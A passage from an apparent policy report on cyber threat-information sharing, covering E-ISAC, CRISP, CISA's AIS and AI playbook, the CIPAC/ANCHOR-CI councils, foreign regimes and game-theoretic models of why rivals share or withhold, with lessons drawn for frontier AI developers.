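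E-ISAC has had secure funding for many years, but in July 2026 the American Public Power Association (2026) and two other groups of public power companies objected to NERC's plan to raise assessments by 10.3% a year from 2027 to 2029. Total assessments would reach $153 million, nearly double the $78 million of 2022. The assessments fund all of NERC's work, including E-ISAC. The groups also asked NERC to tie major spending to measurable results and to check whether its growing work on threat intelligence and AI security duplicates that of federal agencies.

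E-ISAC staffs a watch desk around the clock. Its *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) tells members to phone the desk about anything urgent and to use email or the members' portal for routine reports. Members can leave their names off portal posts. The guide encourages them to send incomplete information early and correct it later, since the center may be able to match one utility's odd login attempts with another's.

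The center accepts a wider range of reports than an AI company might expect. The guide lists drones over substations, cut wires and gunfire as well as phishing and malware. In one program, members send their records of physical incidents every week or month, often as a spreadsheet, and get back an analysis of trends and a comparison with other companies. In another, analysts use public search tools to find members' systems that are visible from the internet and look vulnerable, then tell the owners.

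E-ISAC also sends indicators directly to members' security software, in STIX format over TAXII. It runs this exchange on a platform from Cyware, which is also FS-ISAC's platform provider. FS-ISAC paid Cyware $1.1 million in 2024. The two centers therefore share a supplier, the kind of dependence they warn their members about.

Every two years E-ISAC runs GridEx, an exercise in which companies and officials respond to a simulated attack on the grid. HSToday reported that engagement has grown steadily since the program began. Banks also take part, with FS-ISAC coordinating, because a long power cut would soon affect them.

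### The wall between sharing and enforcement

An intruder might get into a utility's network through an account that the utility should have closed months ago. Other utilities need to hear about the intruder, but the old account may also violate one of NERC's security standards, and the utility would be describing it to a part of NERC. Without some protection, a sensible lawyer would advise the utility not to report the intrusion.

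NERC has responded with a code of conduct that forbids E-ISAC staff to pass on information about possible violations, and with other rules that forbid compliance staff to seek such information from E-ISAC, according to Utility Dive. The two groups work separately, with a firewall between their computer networks and, as the security consultant Tom Alrich pointed out, a physical wall through NERC's Washington office.

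E-ISAC's guide also promises members that the center does not carry out compliance reviews, and that it removes identifying details before distributing a report more widely unless the member has explicitly agreed to their release. The guide states that telling E-ISAC about an incident does not satisfy any legal duty to report it, so a utility may have to report the same incident separately to an authority. E-ISAC keeps voluntary reports from enforcement staff, but they may still learn of the violation by other means.

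E-ISAC can share one kind of information with the rest of NERC, which is information used to develop standards. RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing* reports that NERC sought to reassure FERC that this sharing does not breach companies' confidentiality. The people who write security standards benefit from knowing which attacks are succeeding. A utility might still hesitate to report an attack, because its anonymous report could contribute to a new requirement that it then has to pay for.

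The Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a continuation of a US commission on cybersecurity policy, reported in June 2023 that in-house lawyers sometimes advise electricity companies to withhold certain information from E-ISAC for fear of liability. NERC told Utility Dive that its process had worked "effectively and without fail." Even if that is true, lawyers still have reason to be cautious, because they gain little when a client shares information and would have to answer for any report that caused trouble. Alrich considered the fears overblown but agreed with the commission that there was no good solution.

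Moving E-ISAC out of NERC would remove the conflict, but the commission expected that the center would also lose important funding and relationships. Ron Fabela, of the security firm Xona Systems, suggested CISA as a natural home but warned that federal agencies tend to lag behind the private sector in this work. NERC has instead tried to let utilities see the arrangement for themselves. HSToday described an Industry Augmentation Program meant to strengthen members' trust in how E-ISAC protects their information and to let analysts learn from one another.

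The commission still rated energy among the strongest sectors for cooperation between companies and government. This suggests that the lawyers' reluctance has not ruined E-ISAC, but nobody can know how many reports it has prevented.

### Sensors on the utilities' networks

A utility can report only the attacks it notices, and a skilled foreign intelligence service will try to go undetected. The government may know which servers the service uses but be unable to publish a list without revealing how it found out. The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which E-ISAC runs with the Department of Energy, avoids this problem by bringing the utilities' data to people cleared to see the classified information.

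1. **Collection.** A utility joins and installs an *information sharing device*, a sensor that records data about traffic on its ordinary business network. Oil and gas companies can join as well.
2. **Transfer.** The device sends the data in encrypted form to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory in Washington State. The utility continues to own the data.
3. **Analysis.** Analysts look for suspicious patterns, compare one participant's traffic with that of others, and check it against government intelligence, some of it classified. A connection that looked harmless to the utility may lead to a server that an intelligence agency has been watching.
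4. **Reports back.** The utility receives a warning that it can act on without seeing the classified source, and its staff can discuss the warning with the analysts. Findings that matter to other companies can go out more widely without the utility's name.

The warning about the password theft at Alder depended on Alder's own staff spotting the theft. With CRISP, an analyst elsewhere can raise the first alarm after seeing the same server contact three utilities. Utilities also don't have to decide whether each event is worth reporting, because they have agreed in advance to send the data.

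The sensors monitor business networks, not the separate systems that control power equipment, so they may detect an intruder on the way to those systems but could miss one who got in by another route. Analysts may also fail to recognize an attacker whose new servers and unfamiliar method don't match anything in the available intelligence.

The Department of Energy said several years ago that CRISP participants serve more than 75% of electricity customers in the continental United States. Because this figure counts customers, a small number of large utilities can account for most of it while many small ones remain outside. Price may keep some small utilities from joining. E-ISAC describes CRISP as a fee-based service, so companies pay for it separately from NERC's assessments, and its guide doesn't list the fee. A small utility would also need staff with time to act on the warnings.

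Frontier developers might benefit even more from such a program, because foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in model weights. They would also have more to worry about, because records of which machines communicate, when, and how much data they move could reveal something about a developer's training runs, and customers might object to a government laboratory receiving data about their use of a model. A developer could reduce both problems by placing sensors only on its office network, but it would then learn less about attacks on the systems that hold the weights.

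### What carries over to frontier developers

Frontier developers are at least as similar to one another as banks are. They run similar models on similar hardware, and a jailbreak or a fraudulent job applicant that gets past one may well get past another. But there are only a few of them. In a group of six developers, a member that reads every warning and contributes nothing would be a serious problem, though it does little harm among 5,000 banks. A small group also has less data for spotting patterns and gives its members less anonymity.

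Money should be less of an obstacle. A center with a tenth of FS-ISAC's 2024 expenses would cost about $4.6 million a year, or roughly $765,000 for each of six developers, which companies of their size can afford. But if one developer left, the center would lose a sixth of its income along with that developer's reports. Admitting cloud companies and smaller AI firms would spread the cost, but more companies would then have to keep the shared information secret. Some of those firms might prefer the technology sector's existing center, the IT-ISAC, which has objected to creating a separate one for AI.

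Regulators have helped both older centers. In 2014 the council that coordinates federal bank examiners recommended that financial institutions join FS-ISAC, and banks have good reason to listen to their examiners. NERC went further by housing and funding E-ISAC. Frontier developers have no comparable regulator, so their center would have to attract members on its merits. It would also begin without E-ISAC's conflict of interest. If a government body later gained the power to penalize developers for poor security, the center would need rules like NERC's, and companies would trust those rules more readily if they were in place before anyone submitted a report.

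| Feature | Finance | Electricity | A handful of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar members | Yes: more than 5,000 firms, divided into smaller trust groups | Yes: utilities with similar equipment on connected grids | Half: very similar, but too few for strong anonymity or for spotting many patterns |
| A regulator | Yes: encourages membership but stays out of the channels | Yes: NERC owns the center, with a wall between sharing and enforcement | No: nobody with comparable power to push companies into joining, and so far no need for a wall |
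| Shared suppliers | Yes: members' biggest concern, with a direct line to some suppliers during incidents | Yes: many utilities buy the same control equipment and software | Yes, with a complication: some of the cloud companies they rely on also build rival models |
| Stable fees | Mostly: dues rise with size, and the center survived four years of losses | Yes: NERC's assessments, which utilities cannot cancel | Doubtful: the companies can afford it, but one departure would leave a large gap |

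## Government threat-sharing programs and how much they are used

FS-ISAC and E-ISAC each serve one industry, but the US government also runs a free exchange that is open to companies of any kind. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, after the 2015 Act required it to set up a way to receive threat information from companies. CISA now runs AIS. The Act also required inspectors general to review federal sharing every two years, so outsiders know more about the use of AIS than about the use of most private centers. AIS had 304 participants in 2020 and 105 in 2024.

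### How the automated exchange works

To join, a company signs the AIS terms of use, sets up software that can fetch STIX records over TAXII, and identifies itself to CISA's server with a digital certificate. Its software can then collect new threat indicators as they arrive, along with *defensive measures*, which are ways of detecting or blocking a threat.

CISA sorts the records into three collections, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Every participant gets the public collection. Federal agencies that have signed an agreement among themselves also get a federal collection. The third is for companies and other outside organizations that sign a further collaboration agreement with CISA. It had 6,151 records in 2024, compared with almost 5 million in the public collection.

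Participants can also submit what they find, but they don't have to. Software scans each submission for personal information and passes anything doubtful to a human reviewer. CISA removes the sender's identity and forwards the submission to other participants in real time. It also attaches a score giving its opinion of the submission, and recipients can use that score to decide what to block automatically.

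AIS would have saved most of the two and a quarter hours that the sharing center's analyst spent on Alder's report, but an automatic relay would not have told Birch that it was also a target.

### The fall in participants and indicators

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
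| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

In September 2024 the inspector general published an audit of 2021 and 2022. It found that the number of participants had fallen from 304 to 135, the lowest since 2017, as The Record reported, and that the number of shared indicators had dropped by 93%.

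The yearly figures don't fit the idea that the indicators disappeared because participants left. Half the participants left in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18%. The number of indicators then fell by 92% in 2022, when the total number of participants fell by only 15.

One federal agency caused most of the 2022 collapse. It had been supplying about 9 million records but stopped because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into AIS, according to the audit as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the inspector general blamed the loss of participants mainly on CISA, which had done too little to recruit and keep them. The auditors also found that CISA had not worked out what the program cost.

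The rebound in 2024 also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and began passing on indicators that its customers had contributed. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, or about 4.4 million records in each. Because the two counts are so similar, most of these records are probably the same ones counted twice, and the number of distinct indicators was perhaps closer to 5 than to 10 million. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, somewhat more than in 2023 but far less than in 2020.

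The number of participants understates how many organizations AIS reaches, because sharing centers can join and relay what they receive to their own members. The number of indicators shared is a poor measure of the program's value. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, even as AIS grew.

Participants told CISA that the volume of information bothered them less than the difficulty of finding what mattered to their sector. AIS has no separate collections for sectors, so a hospital gets the same public feed as a bank. Some security products also don't support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, so their users can't easily act on what they receive. Federal agencies were often reluctant to add their own findings to the public collection. The law firm Wiley gave further reasons in *CISA 2015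 Reauthorization* (the title refers to the 2015 Act, not the agency): companies still worried about liability and felt that the government gave them little in return.

The private participants who answered the inspector general's questions in 2025 did say that AIS was useful and helped protect their systems. But only 10 of the 135 participants the inspector general approached replied, and none were federal agencies. Those who answer such a survey are also likely to be the ones who use the service most.

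AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. CISA told the inspector general in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to close AIS, even if the 2015 Act expired. It promised to finish weighing the program's costs and benefits by June 2026. It also planned to combine AIS with commercial threat feeds and other government systems in a broader platform.

A frontier developer could join AIS and receive the addresses of servers that attackers are using against all kinds of organizations. The feed is worth having if it is free, but large companies can buy similar ones. Like any STIX exchange, AIS also has difficulty sharing information about jailbreaks and poisoned training data.

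### The AI playbook of January 2025

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 for threats that people need to discuss. Company security teams and government staff use it to plan for attacks and work together during them. In January 2025, the Collaborative published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a voluntary procedure for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The playbook followed two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which officials and AI companies worked through simulated incidents.

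CISA announced the playbook as a guide both to what companies might share and to what the agency would do with it. The checklist for companies covers roughly what an investigator would want to know first:

- what happened, and how and when the company noticed
- which models, data or other systems it affected
- what the attacker did, and any threat indicators left behind
- who else may be affected
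- what the company has done to contain or fix the problem

A company can send an incomplete report and add to it later. The company should also attach a Traffic Light Protocol label.

CISA's staff then check the report and compare it with information from other companies and agencies. If the same weakness could affect others, they work out with the reporting company whom to tell and what those recipients can do. CISA might warn a few developers privately or publish an advisory. It can also bring in the maker of a vulnerable product to prepare a fix.

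CISA's playbook is about cybersecurity, so it is well suited to an incident in which someone breaks into a company's network and copies part of a model's weights. That is a theft of data from a computer system, and CISA has dealt with thousands of those. The playbook is less suited to a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, because nobody has stolen anything and the computers are working normally. The "capabilities of concern" that the Frontier Model Forum wants its members to discuss therefore fall largely outside the playbook.

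The playbook's usefulness also depends on the staff available to answer. The inspector general's figures cover AIS but not the Collaborative, so they don't show how many AI companies have followed the procedure.

### Secret intelligence for people without clearances

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 partly to warn companies about threats that an intelligence agency may detect long before developers do, such as a foreign service trying to steal model weights. The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which exchanges threat information with companies, at an unclassified level when possible. The AI Security Center has also published guidance with CISA and foreign partners on deploying AI systems securely and protecting training data. AI companies with Defense Department contracts can usually get free services from the Collaboration Center, such as a filter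 that stops staff computers from connecting to known malicious sites.

Agencies commonly use a *tear line* to cut down secret reports. The analyst writes the full report, draws a line, and below it writes a version that leaves out how the agency got the information. Above the line, the analyst might describe an intercepted conversation between two hackers. Below it, the analyst would tell Alder to look for connections to a certain server since March. Alder can act on this at once but cannot judge how good the evidence is. A warning may also lose so much detail that the company cannot act on it.

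Another way to share classified threat information is to give company staff security clearances. DHS counted 1,991 active private-sector clearances in 2024, including 396 it granted that year. A cleared engineer can read a classified report but may be unable to tell uncleared colleagues why they should rebuild a server. The electricity sensor program avoids this problem by sending utilities' data to cleared analysts.

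CISA also tried sending out the classified indicators themselves. In 2023 it shared 2,315 of them with a small number of infrastructure companies, through a service that used them to block attacks. It closed the service that December and shared none in 2024, because it had decided that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their successes justified. This is a reason to expect less from giving AI companies secret lists of addresses. It is less relevant to briefings on a foreign intelligence service's goals and methods.

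### The council that met in private

A company can report an attack to an agency without coming under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. But when a group of companies meets regularly with officials to agree on advice, the act generally requires the group to meet in public and release its papers. Few power companies would discuss the grid's weak points under those conditions.

In 2006 DHS created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempted it from the open-meetings law, using an authority Congress had given it four years earlier. Under CIPAC, councils of companies from each critical infrastructure sector could meet privately with matching councils of officials. DHS explained in its founding notice in the Federal Register (2006) that the law required 15 days' notice even to close a meeting, which could rule out an urgent one. The law had exceptions, but companies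 did not want to rely on a court agreeing that the exceptions applied.

After DHS abruptly ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025, some industries shared less information with the government. The oil and gas sector stopped passing on the findings of its cyber working group, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

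A company could still legally have warned officials about an attack. CISA (2024) had said in its FAQ that meetings held only to provide information or briefings did not need CIPAC. A single company's warning would not have counted as collective advice, though the working group's findings may have. Companies were probably more cautious than the law required, like the utilities that hesitate to report to E-ISAC.

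On July 1, 2026, DHS established a replacement for CIPAC, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Accounts differ on whether it keeps CIPAC's legal protections. Smart Cities Dive reported that the new body lacked CIPAC's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* also describes CIPAC as having protected executives from antitrust and regulatory exposure. But FDD wrote that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

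CIPAC's own documents support FDD. Neither the 2006 notice nor DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) gives anyone immunity from lawsuits, regulators or competition law. Both exempt CIPAC from the open-meetings law, and the notice quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* does the same for ANCHOR-CI. Under the charter, a company that wanted legal protection for a document had to rely on another law and mark the document accordingly.

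CIPAC's records were subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. A former CISA official, writing in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, said it was a common misconception that they were exempt. Officials could withhold trade secrets and some other material under the Act's ordinary exemptions.

| | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
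|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the open-meetings law | Yes | Yes |
| Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | No | No |
| Own protection from liability | None | None |
| Duration | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable |
| Who decides on industry members | The sectors' self-governed councils | CISA's director |
| Rules on ethics, meetings and records | Set out in the charter | Mostly left to later documents |

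Executives may have felt protected under CIPAC because reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers could not attend the meetings. ANCHOR-CI restores that real benefit. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, still has a point in asking the government to address the legal risks of sharing, but CIPAC had not removed those risks either.

The larger change is in who controls the councils. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the agency now has authority over who participates, and that membership should not depend on an administration's favor. FDD saw an advantage in the change because CISA could convene people faster without waiting for an industry to reach consensus. But a company that needs an official's approval to stay on a council may be less willing to tell officials that their plan is bad.

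AI companies could gain from the new structure. CIPAC was organized around the established sectors, and HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that cloud providers and data center operators did not fit naturally into any of them. ANCHOR-CI adds councils for particular industries, regions and cross-sector threats, and the former official writing in CyberScoop suggested AI threats as a subject for one. Such a council could advise the government on protecting model weights. It would not replace a sharing center, because its main purpose is to agree on recommendations, not to send companies technical details such as a server address within hours.

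### Cuts to CISA and to the states' center

CIPAC ended during wider cuts at DHS. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and DHS closed other advisory bodies. CyberScoop reported that many infrastructure operators had lost the federal threat intelligence and support they relied on. The effects of the staff cuts and the loss of CIPAC are hard to separate because both happened in the same year. But whatever the legal framework, a company that calls about an attack needs CISA staff to answer.

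The government also stopped paying for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs MS-ISAC and had long used federal money to offer most of its services free. CISA cut about $10 million a year from its support in March 2025 and ended the funding agreement that September. The agency said it would instead help states and towns directly through grants, free tools and its regional advisers. MS-ISAC switched to paid membership.

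A large state can afford dues, but a small town or rural school district may have one person looking after all its computers and no budget for threat intelligence. These are the members a center can least easily replace or reach another way. If they left, the remaining members would also lose early warnings, since an attack on one town's payroll system is often the first sign of a wider campaign.

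When DHS set up ANCHOR-CI's regional councils, it argued that state and local authorities are best placed to manage security and resilience. But infrastructure operators worry that local governments are not ready to deal with sophisticated hackers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Fewer of those governments are likely to receive warnings from the states' center now that it charges fees.

This affects AI companies because people use their models in attacks. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others named water systems as likely targets, and local governments own many of these systems. If a developer noticed a customer using its model to probe small water utilities, MS-ISAC would be an obvious place to send a warning, but the warning would now reach only member utilities and towns.

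### Britain and the European Union

Britain's NCSC, which advises companies on security, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and has no power to fine anyone. Through a program called Industry 100, companies lend it staff, usually part-time, who work beside its analysts while their employers keep paying them. To use the NCSC's free Early Warning service, an organization registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC notifies it when its information feeds show a possible attack or weakness involving one of them. This spares the organization the sorting that AIS participants complained about. However, the service is narrower than AIS because a company hears only about its own systems, not about attacks on its rivals.

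The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 requires member states to let companies share information voluntarily, but it also requires companies in important sectors, including cloud providers and data centers, to report significant incidents to an authority. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Authorities can therefore learn of attacks that companies would have preferred to keep quiet, which no American sharing program can ensure. To keep these duties from discouraging voluntary reports, NIS2 provides that a company that reports voluntarily takes on no additional obligations.

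## Why rivals share, why they hold back, and what sharing is worth

European law can require a company to report an attack to an authority, but it does not require the company to warn its competitors. Warning a competitor takes staff time, may help that competitor keep customers it would otherwise have lost, and brings the sender no immediate benefit. Economists who studied the early ISACs agreed that members would share too little if left to themselves, but disagreed about whether fierce competition makes this worse.

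### Two models of the incentive to share

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two companies that each spend money to protect confidential data. More spending makes a breach less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. When one company shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other, at no cost to itself. The researchers assumed that a breach costs the victim a fixed amount and that neither company gains from the other's breach. They knew that real rivals do gain, but wanted to see whether companies would hold back information even without that motive.

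If a center can force both companies to share, each spends less on security because it can also use what its partner learns. In the simplest version of the model, a company that would spend $9 million alone spends $6 million when it receives half of what an identical partner learns. The partner's information is worth another $3 million to it, so the company is exactly as safe as before and saves $3 million.

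Sharing can also make a company less secure. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a company that would lose 100 in a breach cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when it starts receiving information, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still comes out ahead because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses. But the calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the center. If the data were model weights, the public might prefer that the company had not cut its spending.

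Gordon and colleagues concluded that when each company chooses how much to share, the only equilibrium, meaning an outcome neither would want to change on its own, is for both to share nothing. When Alder shares more, Birch cuts its own security spending and then has less knowledge to send back. This result depends on shared information substituting for a company's own spending, so that the more Birch hears from Alder, the less it gains from its next dollar of security spending. That seems right for a tested jailbreak filter, which might save Birch from building one, but wrong for news that a foreign intelligence service is after engineers' passwords, which would probably make Birch spend more.

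*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing companies that sell similar products. They first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A company that shares can lose customers, because news of its breaches may leak. But sharing also makes customers more confident in the company that receives the information, so that company can charge more, and the sender can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. Companies whose products are close substitutes would lose the most in a price war, so in this model they share more than companies that barely compete. Larger companies also share more in the model.

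All of this requires that sharing raise demand for the recipient's product. If it lowers demand, two similar companies will share nothing. The incentive to share also weakens when security costs grow with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's cost per sale and lets it cut prices. AI developers may well face such costs, since a misuse filter that checks every request costs more to run as use grows.

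It is unclear whether the main condition holds for AI. A hospital choosing a model is unlikely to ask whether the developer gets warnings from its rivals. But a bad enough incident at one developer might put customers off all of them, which would give each a reason to protect the others. Neither paper tested its model against data from real centers, and both called for studies that would.

### The same choice, made many times

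In both models, companies choose how much to share only once. Members of a real center deal with one another repeatedly, so if a bank withholds information, others may later withhold theirs. A small example shows how much this can matter.

In each round, Alder and Birch each learn of an attack that threatens the other. An attack costs the victim 10 if it succeeds. A warning lowers the chance of success from 50% to 20%, so it is worth 3 (30% of 10) to the company that receives it. Sending a warning costs 1 in staff time and legal review.

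| | Birch shares | Birch withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder shares** | Alder 2, Birch 2 | Alder −1, Birch 3 |
| **Alder withholds** | Alder 3, Birch −1 | Alder 0, Birch 0 |

Alder and Birch each get 1 more by withholding than by sharing, whatever the other does. In a single round, both therefore withhold and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had shared.

If the rounds instead continue indefinitely, and each company will stop sharing for good if the other ever withholds, the outcome depends on the *discount factor*, *d*. This is the value of a gain in the next round as a fraction of the same gain today. Sharing forever is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − *d*). Withholding is worth 3 now and nothing afterward. Sharing is therefore at least as good when *d* is at least 1/3, as it is for most companies.

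If the two companies are rivals, a successful attack on Birch might also send business worth 5 to Alder. A warning that makes the attack 30 percentage points less likely would then cost Alder another 1.5 on average. This raises the total cost of sending a warning to 2.5, and each company gains only 0.5 per round from cooperating. The condition becomes 0.5/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3, and the threshold for *d* rises to 5/6. If Alder gained two-thirds or more of what Birch lost, no amount of patience would sustain sharing.

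The threat to stop sharing also works only if Birch can tell that Alder has withheld something. Birch may find out months later, when an investigator discovers that the same attacker had been inside Alder's network first. If Alder can get away with one extra round of silence, both thresholds go up:

| Cost of sending a warning | Lowest discount factor if the partner notices at once | If the partner notices one round late |
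|---|---|---|
| 1 (staff time only) | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 2.5 (with lost advantage) | 0.83 | 0.91 |

For a few fiercely competing developers, a threshold of 5/6 is demanding, mainly because the discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next round. Even two perfectly patient companies would fail to cooperate if they thought the arrangement had a one-in-five chance of collapsing before the next exchange. A developer might expect to pull far ahead of its rivals, run out of money, or lose the executive who supported the agreement. Long gaps between rounds also make cooperation harder. If companies exchange only rare, grave warnings, the next one may be years away, and AI companies can't predict very far ahead. Frequent exchanges of minor warnings would give each company a more immediate reason to keep cooperating.

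Rivalry also discourages sharing about some threats more than others. If a foreign government steals Birch's weights, Alder gains little and may face a new competitor running the stolen model. If newspapers report an embarrassing jailbreak of Birch's model, some of Birch's customers may well move to Alder. The example suggests that developers will warn one another about thieves more readily than about faults in their own products, even though a jailbreak found on one model often threatens the others.

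In theory, sharing is hardest to sustain between only two companies. With six developers, each could receive five warnings worth 3 apiece while writing its own only once. If a victim's lost business were spread evenly among the other five, the lost advantage would still total 1.5, and the threshold would fall from 5/6 to 1/6. The other five could also expel a member that doesn't share and carry on, a more believable threat than ending the whole arrangement. But this assumes that the five warnings concern different attacks and that the others can tell who is holding back. Two developers that mostly compete with each other would also remain closer to the two-company case.

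### Other reasons to keep quiet

The example puts the sender's direct cost at 1, but a company's lawyers might put it much higher. The most obvious risk is to the company's reputation. Gal-Or and Ghose cite the online retailer Egghead.com, where a customer backlash after a break-in in 2000 contributed to the company's bankruptcy. A company that tells a center about a breach has to trust everyone there not to repeat it.

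That trust has sometimes failed. In January 2003, the security firm Next Generation Software Services said it had reported vulnerabilities to CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, and that CERT had passed the details to third parties, including potential competitors. The firm cut its ties with CERT. In another case that Gal-Or and Ghose describe, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

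A written warning may also help someone sue the company that sent it, because it shows what the company knew and when. Companies in the early ISACs worried about liability even for information they had shared in good faith, and worried that the public could request any information that reached the government. Competition law adds a risk when the recipients are rivals.

AI developers also have trade secrets to protect, such as how they detect distillation, and their evidence may include customers' private conversations.

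Most companies seem to have found such reasons convincing when the economists were writing. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

### What centers do about free-riding

Gordon and colleagues proposed an exact remedy. The center would charge each member for the losses that other members actually suffered, then pay back a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. If everyone did so, the charges and payments would balance on average. If Birch lost 10 in a breach, Alder would owe 10, less the fixed sum, so Alder would care about Birch's security as much as its own.

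A frontier developer seems unlikely to agree to this. The center would have to verify every loss and know how likely each member was to suffer a breach, and members would have to pay for break-ins they could not have prevented. The authors also mention subsidies linked to how much a company shares, government-subsidized insurance and regulation. They warn that a badly designed reward could encourage breaches.

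Real centers use cruder methods, such as the anonymous sharing at FS-ISAC and E-ISAC, which limits the damage to the sender's reputation. But anonymity also keeps members from seeing who shares nothing. A center's staff can address this by privately counting each member's contributions, though members then have to trust the staff to act on the count.

Ordinary membership fees pay for analysts and keep out people with only a passing interest. They do little about free-riding, because a member pays the same whether it sends a hundred reports or none. A discount for useful reports would change that, but the center would have to judge which reports were useful, or members might send junk to earn the discount.

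*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) reports that other sharing arrangements, such as the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Anti-Phishing Working Group, often require members to give information in order to get it. This requirement comes close to the threat in the two-company example, and it gives rivals a reason to cooperate. They can gain from sharing because, according to earlier research, anti-phishing companies missed many fake sites that were aimed at their own customers and already known to competitors.

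The drawback of requiring contributions is that a company with little to offer can't join. A small AI company may have three security staff and few detections, yet hold customer data that attackers want. If a center is meant partly to protect the public, it would make sense to require contributions from large developers and let smaller ones receive basic warnings without contributing.

### How much threat feeds overlap, and how late they are

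The value of sharing depends on what a company learns from others that it would not have found out anyway. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing *threat feeds*, regularly updated lists of threat indicators.

For *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious files' fingerprints between December 2017 and July 2018. Some were public, some came from paid services, and some came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of companies share data. In four of the six categories of address feed, including spam and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), over 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. Feeds of addresses scanning the internet for weaknesses overlapped most, but even there 73% of addresses appeared in only one feed. The team's data from 2016 showed much the same pattern.

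Li and colleagues checked what the feeds missed by using a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. Over three months, it detected about 20.7 million addresses that appeared to be scanning. All the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. The median delay between the telescope detecting an address and a feed listing it was one to three days for most feeds and almost nine days for one. Some feeds also included addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, which few companies would want to block.

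Expensive feeds had similar gaps. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators matched, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second did so on average more than a month after the first. That average is imprecise because it comes from only 44 indicators, but even a week's delay would make many server addresses useless.

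*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined about 6 million STIX objects that ten public sources released between 2014 and 2023. Only about 4% were duplicates across providers. About 72% of malicious web addresses appeared in these sources by the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses with dozens of security scanners. Malware signatures appeared much more slowly, even though other research suggests that about half of malware samples are active for only a day.

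Little of the same data would stay useful after a single attack. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of it, and only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that security software could use to detect an attack. Jin and colleagues also found errors in 19% of the entries on attackers. STIX can hold descriptions of attack techniques, but contributors mostly supply lists of signatures and addresses.

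Low overlap between feeds may mean that each company sees only a small part of what attackers are doing, which would be a reason to share. It may also mean that attackers use a fresh server for every victim, in which case Alder's indicator is no use to Birch. The comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations or show how many attacks the feeds stopped.

### A sharing community for the pandemic

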